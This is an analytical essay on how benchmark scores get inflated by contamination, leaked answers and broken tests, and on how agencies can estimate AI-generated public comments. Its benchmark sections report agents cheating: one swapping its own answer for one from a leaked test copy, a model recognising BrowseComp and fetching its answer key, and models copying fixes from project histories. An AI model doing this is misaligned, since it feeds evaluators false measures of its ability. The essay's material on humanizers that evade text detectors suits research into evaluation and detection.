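A model may not have memorized the answer to a question in its training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviews earlier experiments in which models had to be trained on a text repeatedly before they could reproduce it, and larger models reproduced more. Failure to reproduce a solution is also weak evidence that a test is new to the model, because the model may still have retained the idea behind the solution.

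Researchers can instead compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes a 2024 study of two older programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The study found a gap of 32–62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training text and on those least similar. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, since problems that appear often on the web may also be easier.

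Even a developer with full access to the training data can be unsure whether a model has already seen a test. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 99.79% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school pupils. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated this score and says that "decontamination is not an exact science".

### Finding the answers during the test

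A model with web access can look up an answer that was not in its training data. Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI named this search-time contamination. In May and June 2025, they tested three agents from the AI search company Perplexity on three benchmarks and recorded every page the agents retrieved. They counted a question as contaminated if an agent had retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models.

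This happened for about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test covering more than a hundred subjects. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and 2–4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the test and submitted that one instead.

Accuracy was mostly higher on the contaminated questions, but those questions might have been easier. To check, the researchers blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the larger of the two possible readings, the inflation of the score on Humanity's Last Exam was

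0.034 × 15 ≈ 0.5 points,

or about 13 questions out of 2,500. At the time, OpenAI's o3 led its smaller o4-mini by 2.2 points on this test, so an error of half a point would not have changed their order. It could reverse the order of two models that were closer together, though less easily if both had searched the same web and found the same leaks. The comparison most at risk is between an agent that can search and a model that cannot.

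The true effect was probably larger, because the researchers looked only for Hugging Face addresses that contained the name of the test. When they limited the agents to pages older than each benchmark, the agents scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA than with unrestricted search. The newer pages may have included both leaked answers and other useful information. GPQA scores barely changed under any restriction, which suggests that the agents needed little help from the web on that test.

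A follow-up, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined what the retrieved pages contained. It used six medical benchmarks and mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches repeatedly and combines what it finds. The study distinguished search results that only pointed to a benchmark or exam site, pages that contained the question without the answer, and pages that contained both. Only the pages with answers consistently helped the agent. On MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, the agent's provisional answer was right 8% of the time before it retrieved such a page and 90% afterwards. The 8% is low partly because the scoring counted a step with no provisional answer as wrong.

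Wang and colleagues conclude from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. The figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on questions where its searches returned no suspicious web addresses. But those questions may have been harder than the rest, and the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which can have added at most 2 points to its overall score.

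The leak was much larger on MedMCQA, an older benchmark that many exam-preparation sites have copied. The agent found answers to 24% of the questions and got about 95% of these right, compared with 85% of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaked answers raised its score by about 2.4 percentage points (0.24 × 10).

Even a high leak rate may inflate a benchmark score only slightly. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added very little to its score.

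It is not always clear whether finding an answer should count against an agent. Valyu Deep Research seems to search selected sources such as the medical research database PubMed. The agent found no leaked answers on MedQA but had a leak rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. A doctor who asks about a treatment wants the agent to find the article that answers her question. But if the test is meant to measure reasoning from the article's data, an agent can skip that reasoning by reading the published conclusion.

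Companies can block known sources of leaks, but only imperfectly. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic bans a list of sites, and a model flags suspicious runs for people to review. An improved check later found three more cases, which lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 with web access from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### Traces of earlier agents

BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. According to *LakeQA* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, the people who wrote BrowseComp's 1,266 questions started with a fact and added clues until no other answer fitted. They checked that up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer, and made a question harder if another person could solve it within ten minutes. These questions are unusual, so an agent's searches for the answers rarely resemble anything else on the web.

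In March 2026 Anthropic described an unexpected side effect of running agents on BrowseComp. Some shopping sites automatically turn each search query into a permanent page with the query in its address. When an agent types a clue into one of these sites' search boxes, it creates a page that a search engine can list and another agent working on the same question can find. One agent that found such pages correctly concluded that other agents had been working on the same puzzle.

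The pages can record earlier agents' reasoning even when they don't contain the answer. If an agent had guessed the right person and searched for the name to confirm it, the page's address would pass that guess on to later agents. A wrong guess could mislead the next agent. Even a page with no useful guess is a hint that the question comes from a test. Nobody appears to have measured how much these traces help or hurt.

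This contamination happens without anyone gaming the test. Neither the shop nor the company running the test wants to spread clues, but the shop's record of customer searches now includes pieces of a puzzle. These traces can accumulate each time any company runs the test, unlike a copy of the answers that someone uploads once. Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes recognised the test and retrieved its answer key.

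The effect on the score was small. Anthropic's improved check flagged 11 questions that a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right. Losing three correct answers on a test of 1,266 questions lowers the score by 0.24 points, which matches Anthropic's correction from 86.81% to 86.57%. If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the score would have been about 85.9%.

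The correction covers every kind of unintended solution that the check found, so traces from earlier agents account for at most 0.24 points of it. An error of this size is too small to undermine the claim that the team scored above 80% or to erase its lead of nearly 3 points over a single agent, but it could erase a lead of a tenth of a point over a competitor.

The same problem affected a weaker model's score somewhat more. Anthropic also flagged 11 questions for a team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents. The agents got only five right on the second attempt, which lowered their score from 82.62% to 82.07%. Eleven questions are too few to establish a pattern, but a leak should help a model more if it could not have found the answers otherwise.

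Anthropic's original check missed some of these cases, and the improved one may have missed others. No check of an agent's searches can find questions the agent answered from memory.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench measures whether a model can fix faults in real software. Each problem comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The model receives the report and the code from before the fault was fixed, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the fault is gone and everything else still works.

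In 2024 OpenAI and a group of software engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems and selected 500 that seemed fair to form SWE-bench Verified. Announcements of new models soon included SWE-bench Verified scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 heads of corporate IT, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argues that models had seen some of the answers and that many of the hidden tests were faulty.

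To look for contamination, OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or word-for-word details of the description for some problems. Google's model needed only a problem's identification number to produce both. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. The examples are strong evidence that each model's training data included some of the problems, but they do not show how many points this added to the models' scores.

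Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated the effect of familiarity by disguising the code. They renamed and reordered files and functions and rewrote code near the bug, without changing what the software did. They also reworded the problem descriptions. Three models' solve rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points on the disguised problems. A fourth model's rate fell by 14.4 points, but it attempted only the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage.

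Disguised code might simply be harder to work with, so the researchers tested one of the models, GPT-5.4-mini, on 110 problems that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, although a test with so few solved problems could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points.

Familiarity with a project is also different from having seen a particular repair. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points for three of the models, and it would probably slow down an experienced programmer too. In one problem from Django, a widely used tool for building websites, an agent took 217 steps with the disguise and 37 without it, but submitted the same repair. A company that uses Django benefits from a model's familiarity with it, but for a company with private code, the lower score is a better guide.

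The faulty tests usually caused the opposite error by rejecting correct repairs. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for work that nobody had asked the model to do. The 59.4% applies only to these difficult problems, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark.

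Contamination can cancel out a faulty test that requires details missing from the problem, because a model that has memorized the original repair can supply them. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning roughly identified the version of Django that had introduced it. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points on a 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

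OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

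An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15–24% of the problems were unsolvable. The two results are compatible, because a broken problem can also be too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers in OpenAI's audit most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, as the main fault.

If the audit's figure of 30% broken problems is right, the model with the best score, 80.3%, must have passed broken problems that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain many of these passes, and the model may sometimes have guessed an unstated requirement. But it may also have remembered the original repair or copied it.

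The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A project's history records past changes to its code and can include the repair that the model is supposed to write. A model could cheat this way during the test even if its training data contained nothing about the project.

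| Problem | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model remembers the repair from its training data | Too high |
| Overly strict test | The hidden tests require a name that the description omits | Too low |
| Weak test | The hidden tests accept an incomplete repair | Too high |
| Cheating | The model copies the repair from the project's history | Too high |

These problems need different solutions. Newer questions would reduce contamination but would not repair a bad test, and a perfect test would still accept a copied answer. Some cases fit more than one category. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study of the original SWE-bench in which 32.67% of successful repairs had the solution in the problem's text or comments. A model that uses such a solution is not cheating, since the solution came with the problem. During a web search, an agent is cheating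 if it sets out to find the answer key, but if it comes across an answer while researching the question, the problem is contamination.

Developers acknowledge the problem but still publish the scores. Ganhotra points to OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5, which says AI companies have seen evidence of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 reports signs of memorisation on some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and a multilingual version. OpenAI has not published its verdict on each problem in Pro, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores using only the sound problems.

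*SWE Atlas* (2026), which presents a newer programming benchmark, checked for memorised answers by comparing models' successful solutions with the reference solutions, and found little resemblance. This is good evidence that the models were not reciting the answers, but a model could still have remembered an approach and written its own version.

### A test built from recent facts

Researchers can also keep a test unfamiliar by asking about things that happened after the model's training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduces 335 questions in the style of BrowseComp, each of which depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before its construction. The facts come from databases of news, films, video games, sport, earthquakes and software security flaws. The researchers left out major events because models can learn about them quickly through later training.

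The LiveBrowseComp paper first tested how much models could answer from memory, without any tools. One model answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, but no model exceeded 2% on the new LiveBrowseComp questions. With web search, 11 models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp and between 28.0% and 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp. The abstract gives the drop as 25–40 points, but the detailed results give a range of about 14 to 36.

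Contamination cannot be blamed for the whole drop. As *LiveBrowseComp* itself points out, a model can know an old fact from an ordinary web page without having seen the question. If a question describes a college that held a particular event in 2002, a model that has read the college's website can guess the answer and use a search to confirm it, as a well-read person would.

The new questions might also be harder to research. The researchers chose obscure events, and search engines may list few pages about something that happened last month. To test this, they asked people to attempt both sets using only web search. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took about as long on each. This is good evidence against a large difference in difficulty for people, but agents use different search tools and may struggle with different things. The agents also needed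 more searches on the new questions, and they were not allowed to summarise earlier work when their context windows filled up, which probably hurt them more on the longer searches.

Another experiment tested how agents combine memory with search by removing every document that supported the right answer from a searchable collection, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly without searching, but only 6.2% when they searched this collection. *LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as a sign that agents mainly use search to confirm what they already suspect. But for at least some of the lost answers, the agent may have behaved sensibly by dropping a guess it could find no support for, even though the guess was right.

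The change in rankings was modest. DeepSeek v3.2 came last of the 11 models on BrowseComp but overtook several competitors on the new questions, and GLM 5.1 fell from fourth place to seventh. The top three models on both tests were Seed 2.0, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With only 11 models, chance could account for much of that difference.

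Which score is more valid depends on what the user needs. A journalist who wants an agent to investigate last week's events should rely on LiveBrowseComp, because the agent will have to find facts it does not know. For someone who asks about history, a model's existing knowledge is part of its usefulness, and a test that excludes this knowledge will underestimate how useful the model is.

Recent questions also lose their advantage over time. The training data of later models will include many of the facts, and the benchmark is available on Hugging Face, where Perplexity's agents found copies of older tests with their answers.

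## Estimating how much activity is synthetic

Whether synthetic activity changes a decision depends on how much of it there is. The usual way to estimate this for text is to run a detector, software that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. If an agency runs a detector on 1,000 comments and it flags 60, the agency might report that 6% are synthetic. That figure is probably wrong, because the detector will have flagged some comments that people wrote and missed some that AI wrote.

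### Correcting the flagged share

The detection rate is the share of synthetic comments that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human comments that it flags by mistake. If p is the true synthetic share, then

flagged share = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-positive rate.

Solving for p gives

estimated share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

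Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which make the same two kinds of mistake. Ausvet, an epidemiology consultancy, offers an online calculator for it.

Suppose the agency's detector flags 60 of 1,000 comments, and that it catches 90% of synthetic comments and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The estimated synthetic share is (0.06 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 4.5%, which is 45 comments. The detector caught about 41 of these and wrongly flagged about 19 of the 955 human comments, so roughly a third of the flagged comments are human.

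With a false-positive rate of 5%, the estimate falls to 0.01/0.85, or about 1.2%, and humans wrote about 49 of the 60 flagged comments. With a rate of 7%, the estimate is negative, which is impossible for a share. Ausvet's calculator marks such results as inconsistent with the assumed error rates.

The difference between 4.5% and 1.2% matters only if the decision is close. If the margin is 20%, the decision stands under either estimate. If the margin is 3%, the first estimate would overturn the decision and the second would not, so the agency would have to know its detector's false-positive rate to within a couple of percentage points.

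### How often text detectors are wrong

Early detectors were especially likely to mistake the work of people writing in a second language for AI-generated text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) describes a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English exam essays by non-native speakers. The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

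Some publicly available detectors are still this bad. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company before ChatGPT's release. The false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Results from a detector that flags every text can't be used to estimate how much is synthetic, because its detection and false-positive rates are equal and the correction would require dividing by zero.

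The false-positive rate also depends on how polished the writing is. After a professional editor revised the manuscripts, one detector's rate rose from about 25% to 32% and another's fell from about 17% to 8%. An agency therefore can't assume a rate measured on lawyers' letters applies to letters from the public.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that three commercial detectors wrongly flagged far less human writing than an open-source one. It tested them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, reviews and résumés, and on AI versions of the same passages. At a middling cut-off, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%, while the open-source detector flagged 95%.

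A detector gives each text a score, and its user can choose how high the score must be to count as AI. A higher cut-off reduces false positives but misses more AI text. When Jabarian and Imas raised Originality.ai's cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, its false-positive rate fell from 0.27% to 0.11%, but the share of passages by Claude Opus 4 that it missed rose from 30% to 42%. Someone who might accuse an individual needs a low false-positive rate, but a higher one is acceptable for estimating a total if the rate is known.

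Short texts are harder to classify. On human-written reviews of fewer than 50 words, GPTZero's false-positive rate was about 3% and Pangram's about 2%. Comments from individuals are also often very short.

More recent tests also found few false positives. The research group Epoch AI tested the detectors' June 2026 versions on 495 human passages by 99 authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts. But as a rule of thumb, a detector that makes no mistakes on n independent texts could still have a true error rate as high as 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 texts. If a docket's true synthetic share is 1%, an error rate that high could produce more false alarms than correct detections.

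The most useful way for an agency to check a detector is to run it on the agency's own documents from before ChatGPT. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines about 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, and half of the admissions cycles it covers predated ChatGPT. In those earlier cycles, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. Almost none of these applicants could have used a chatbot, so these are false-positive rates for the same kind of text the study examines. By 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, and false positives could explain very little of that.

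Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants, so these two detectors do not seem to share much of the early detectors' bias. However, in 2025 GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants, compared with 39% of domestic ones. An institution that discarded every flagged text would exclude a much larger share of international applicants, even if the detector made no mistakes.

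Old documents cannot be used to estimate a detection rate, because they contain no AI text. An agency could estimate the rate using comments it generates itself, but a campaign may use different models and try to avoid detection. In Epoch AI's test, the detectors caught almost all passages that models wrote from a short prompt. When the models imitated a particular author, the detectors missed 10–18% of passages overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific passages.

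### Edited and disguised text

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on human writing that AI has polished, the case that matters most for counting people. They asked a model to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. They also had the model write new abstracts from the articles, then ran all the texts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors.

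The table combines their results for the older abstracts with those of the other studies.

| Source | Text | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Human passages in six genres | 0% | 0.7% |
| Epoch AI | Human passages by 99 authors | 0% | 0% |
| Isley and colleagues | Human essays, counted per applicant | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Karr and colleagues | Human abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
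| Karr and colleagues | Human abstracts that AI had polished | 64% | 38% |
| Epoch AI | AI passages from a short prompt | 100% | 99% |
| Epoch AI | AI passages imitating an author | 90% | 89% |
| Karr and colleagues | AI rewrites and new abstracts after a humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

As the polished abstracts show, even a corrected estimate can be badly wrong, because the formula sorts comments into human and synthetic, and AI-assisted comments do not fit reliably into either group. Suppose people write all 1,000 comments in a docket, and 100 of the writers have a chatbot polish their text. If a detector flags 64% of the polished comments and no others, an official who assumes a detection rate of 90% and no false positives will estimate that 7.1% of the docket is synthetic, when the true share is zero.

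Karr and colleagues' instructions allowed more than a grammar check, so lighter editing might trigger fewer flags. But many people who ask a chatbot to improve a letter will accept all its changes.

The humanizer has the opposite effect, because it makes synthetic text look human. Jabarian and Imas found that a different humanizer defeated GPTZero about half the time or more, but Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. A detection rate measured against one humanizer is therefore a poor guide to the rate against another. A campaign can also test its letters on a commercial detector before sending them.

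Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2% of those in chemistry. They warn that detectors behave unevenly across subjects, and they found that long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher scores. But neither detector flagged any of the older abstracts in these subjects, so most of the difference is more likely due to theologians using AI than to false positives.

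### Two dockets at the Federal Communications Commission

The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports one of the few tests of an AI-text detector on real public comments. The think tank ran the detector Pangram on all 61 comments in an FCC proceeding on replacing old telephone networks and all 83 in another on satellite licensing.

Pangram classed 131 of the 144 comments (91%) as fully human. It found some sign of AI in the other 13 and classed two of them, one in each docket, as fully AI-generated (1.4% of the total). Correcting for a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5% gives an estimate of about 1%, or one or two comments.

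Pangram also scored overlapping passages within each document. It flagged 45 of 972 passages (4.6%) in the telephone docket and 11 of 919 (1.2%) in the satellite docket. Because long filings contain many more passages than short letters, these percentages don't measure the share of commenters whose text was flagged. A single company's lawyers could account for most of the flagged passages in a docket.

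A filing by the satellite company Embratel TVSAT may show partial use of AI. Pangram found almost no sign of AI in the opening sections, including those on the company and on foreign ownership. Several later passages, on subjects such as the spacing of satellites, scored above 50%, and one scored 79%. The institute suggests that lawyers wrote the core and used AI for the more routine sections, which is plausible, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm it. The filing represents the company's position however it was written, so it belongs in a count of organisations that commented.

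The post reporting the test is another example. According to a note at the top, Claude wrote all of it from prompts by Scott Wallsten, the institute's president. A perfect detector would flag the post, but a person chose the subject, a colleague collected the data, and the institute published it under its own name.

The test is good evidence that AI-generated comments had not flooded these two dockets. In theory, commenters could have evaded detection with a humanizer, and if that had cut the detection rate to 4%, two flagged comments would be consistent with about 50 synthetic ones. But trade groups and companies commenting under their own names have little reason to disguise their use of AI.

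As the institute itself notes, the result cannot be extended to the dockets that worry people most. Industry and advocacy organisations submitted most of the 144 comments, but a campaign to simulate public support would choose a proceeding that attracts thousands of individuals. Even for similar specialist dockets, 144 comments are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of such comments, the share that Pangram would class as fully AI-generated could be from about 0.2% to 5%.

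The institute could improve the estimate by running Pangram on FCC filings from before November 2022. Those filings would provide a false-positive rate for regulatory prose, as the old essays did for admissions.

### Asking the people named on the comments

An agency can also contact the people whose names appear on comments and ask whether they sent them. This avoids the problem of judging authorship from wording, but many people will not reply. Their silence limits what the agency can conclude:

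lowest possible false share = denials / people contacted

highest possible false share = (people contacted − confirmations) / people contacted.

Of the 172 people whom the South Coast air district contacted, two confirmed their emails, three denied knowledge of them, and the other 167 did not reply. The share of false emails among the 172 was therefore between 1.7% (3/172), if all the emails from people who did not reply were genuine, and 98.8% (170/172), if all of them were false. If the 172 were typical of all 20,000 emails, anywhere from about 230 to more than 19,600 could be genuine.

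The five replies alone are too few to establish that 60% of the emails were false. Even if the five were a random sample, three out of five would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, either. People who discover that a stranger has used their name may be angry enough to reply, whereas those who did send an email may see no reason to confirm it. Invented people can't reply, so any emails sent in their names would be missing from the sample.

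A larger sample would not narrow the range if people still did not reply. The gap between the two bounds equals the share who neither confirm nor deny, which was 97% here. If 80% of the 172 had answered, the gap would have been 20 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a few false emails from a mostly false campaign.

Other agencies have received denials but could not calculate a denial rate. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that ten people named on emails opposing air-quality rules in the San Francisco Bay Area said they had not sent them. Ten denials are enough to justify an investigation, but the denial rate would be high if reporters contacted 12 people and low if they contacted 500.

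The best use of this method so far predates generative AI. GAO (2019) announced an email survey of more than 10,000 people who appeared to have commented on federal rules. The samples represented comments that were submitted to ten agencies between 2013 and 2017 and included an email address. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) reports that, depending on the agency, an estimated 48–87% of the people confirmed their comments and 5–30% said they had not made them, with a margin of error of up to 9 percentage points.

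These figures show that a careful survey can produce a useful estimate, and that false attribution was already common in some dockets before chatbots. Some people who denied commenting were probably mistaken, since GAO asked about comments that were 18 months to six years old. If 5% of genuine commenters had forgotten, an agency with a 5% denial rate might have had no false comments.

The survey also missed commenters who left no email address, and most comments at eight of the ten agencies had none. Someone who submits comments under other people's names has good reason to leave the address blank, so the false share could be higher among comments without an address.

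### Timing, metadata and web traffic

Behavioural signals come from how a comment or visit arrived, including its timing, its network address and the technical details that a browser sends to a website. If 600 comments arrive at exactly one per second starting at 3 a.m., a program almost certainly submitted them, even if their wording varies.

The South Coast district contacted people and also used such signals. A spokesperson told Planning Magazine that staff had judged the emails suspect after reviewing their language patterns and metadata. Takemura reports that several messages appeared to come from different people but had the same CiviClick email address.

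A shared address is strong evidence that one platform sent the messages. It is weaker evidence of fraud, because honest campaigns also automate delivery. A platform might use one address to send emails for everyone who has agreed, and the 600 comments could be letters that an association uploaded for its members.

For web traffic, the corrected estimate depends on detection and false-positive rates that are even harder to establish than for text. Cloudflare classed 35.5% of all requests as coming from bots in the third quarter of 2026. If its software caught 95% of bot requests and mislabelled 3% of human ones, the true share would be about 35%. If it caught only 70%, with the same false-positive rate, the true share would be about 49%. Nobody can calibrate the software on old traffic, as Isley and colleagues did with old essays, because bots have been on the web for decades.

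*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026), a University of Bamberg study, tested 10,000 popular websites with each of four automated browser set-ups. Between 7% and 15% of the sites blocked the browser, depending on the set-up, and the researchers attribute 82% of the blocked sites to bot detection. Because every visitor was automated, most of the blocks were correct detections. Osmonbekov mistakenly describes the result as detection systems "misfiring on real traffic". The researchers had no comparable data on human browsing, so the study does not measure how often such systems block people.

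It does show how much detection can depend on a bot identifying itself. The highest block rate, 15%, was for a version of the Chromium browser that runs without a visible window and by default announces this to each website. The researchers then changed the announcement to match an ordinary browser's and revisited the sites that had blocked only this version. Three-quarters of the sites that responded let it in.

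A site can recognise a bot, let it in and still leave it out of its user count, so a low block rate does not necessarily mean that sites failed to recognise the bot. Among the sites that the researchers scanned successfully, 46% checked for traces that only automated browsers leave, far more than the share that blocked such browsers. To estimate the false-positive rate needed for the correction, researchers would have to send people and bots to the same sites and compare how each site classified them.

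### Whether the person agreed

With a perfect text detector, an agency could count exactly how many comments AI had written, but that count could still be a very poor estimate of how many were fake. The detector would flag almost none of the fake comments in the FCC's 2017 net neutrality docket, which predate ChatGPT. In another docket, it might flag thousands of sincere letters from people who had asked a chatbot for help writing them.

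Better text detection cannot fix this, because a letter's wording does not show whether the person named on it agreed to send it. The agency could find out only by asking that person or checking a reliable record of consent.

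## Ways to protect the measurements, and their costs

The South Coast air district asked 172 people about their emails after the campaign was over, and five replied. An agency can avoid much of this nonresponse by asking for proof of identity when a comment arrives, which ties each comment to a person. Other measurements need different protections. Random sampling makes the people who answer resemble the population, keeping a test secret keeps its questions new to the model, and good records let readers discount doubtful entries later. An institution can also stop relying on the count.

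### Identity checks

The simplest check is for the agency to email a confirmation link to the address on each comment and count the comment only if someone clicks it. This would stop a campaign from using strangers' real email addresses without their knowledge, but anyone could still invent a name and open a free email account to match. The agency would also lose comments from sincere people who never see the message.

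Requiring verified accounts makes fake participants harder to create. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes how the survey company checks its panel members. Each must confirm a US mobile number from a paid carrier, not an internet phone number. Verasight also compares members' details with public records such as the voter file, checks that they answer from the place where they registered, and limits how many surveys they can take.

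Such checks make fakes more expensive. In 2017 the broadband industry's campaign paid about 50 cents for each of its 8.5 million fake net neutrality comments. If each comment had needed its own $5 phone number, the phone numbers alone would have cost $42.5 million, about ten times the campaign's budget.

Verasight argues that its limits on surveys leave "no upside" to running a sophisticated AI agent on its panel. The argument is convincing about people who want the rewards, but not about people who want to change a poll's result. Verasight's membership checks also cannot stop a genuine member from giving the questionnaire to a chatbot. Its respondents failed Zhang and colleagues' tests for AI agents more often than people tested in person, so verifying members doesn't seem to guarantee that they answer without AI help.

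Proof of personhood tries to show that a user is one distinct human being without revealing which one. An issuer first checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. It might inspect a passport or, as the company behind World ID does, scan the person's irises. The person's phone then stores a secret number. When she comments on a proposed rule, the phone calculates

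docket code = f(secret, docket name),

where f is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a mathematical proof that the secret belongs to a valid credential, without disclosing the secret. If she comments again on the same rule, the phone produces the same code and the agency can recognise the repeat. On another rule it produces a different code, so nobody can use the codes to link her comments.

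This design could also help websites count the people behind AI agents. If a man's agent visited Reddit forty times and presented a code derived from his credential each time, Reddit could count one person instead of forty, without learning his name.

However, the agency has to trust the issuer. A dishonest issuer could create 10,000 credentials for people who do not exist, and the privacy that protects real commenters would make the fake credentials hard to find.

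A credential also cannot stop its owner from lending it to software. A campaign could pay people to let a program comment for them, and every comment would pass the credential check. Because each comment would need a different lender, credentials protect large totals much better than close results. Finding 8.5 million lenders would be extremely difficult. But 10 to 52 false answers would have reversed the 2024 election polls that Westwood studied, and a campaign could easily find 52 people willing to lend a credential, if the panel lets them in.

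All of these checks exclude some people, such as those who have no passport or smartphone, have moved since registering to vote, or refuse to have their eyes scanned. About 40% of the individuals who wrote to the White House about its AI Action Plan gave no real name, and a rule requiring one would have turned them away or made them identify themselves.

The loss could be especially serious for whistleblowers. An engineer at an AI company might want to tell a regulator that her employer skipped a safety test. If the regulator requires a verified name, her employer might learn it through a leak or a lawsuit. A personhood credential would hide her name, but she would have to trust it, and the details in her comment could still identify her.

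An agency doesn't need to know who a commenter is to investigate a test she describes. It can use anonymous comments for their information and arguments, and exclude them only from its count of people. Officials would then report both the number of comments they received and the number of people they could verify. The second number would be too low because it would leave out real people who commented anonymously, but officials could explain whom they had counted.

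### Random samples

An identity check can show that 20,000 real people wrote to an agency, but not whether the other 17 million residents agree with them. A random sample is better suited to that question, and it is also hard to flood because people can't add themselves to it.

The United States has roughly 130 million households. If a pollster picks 10,000 addresses at random, each household has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of being invited. Someone who controls 100 addresses will probably receive no invitations. To plant 17 false answers, enough to reverse a one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people, a fraudster would need to control about 221,000 addresses on average. On an opt-in panel, 17 accounts could be enough if the panel selected all of them.

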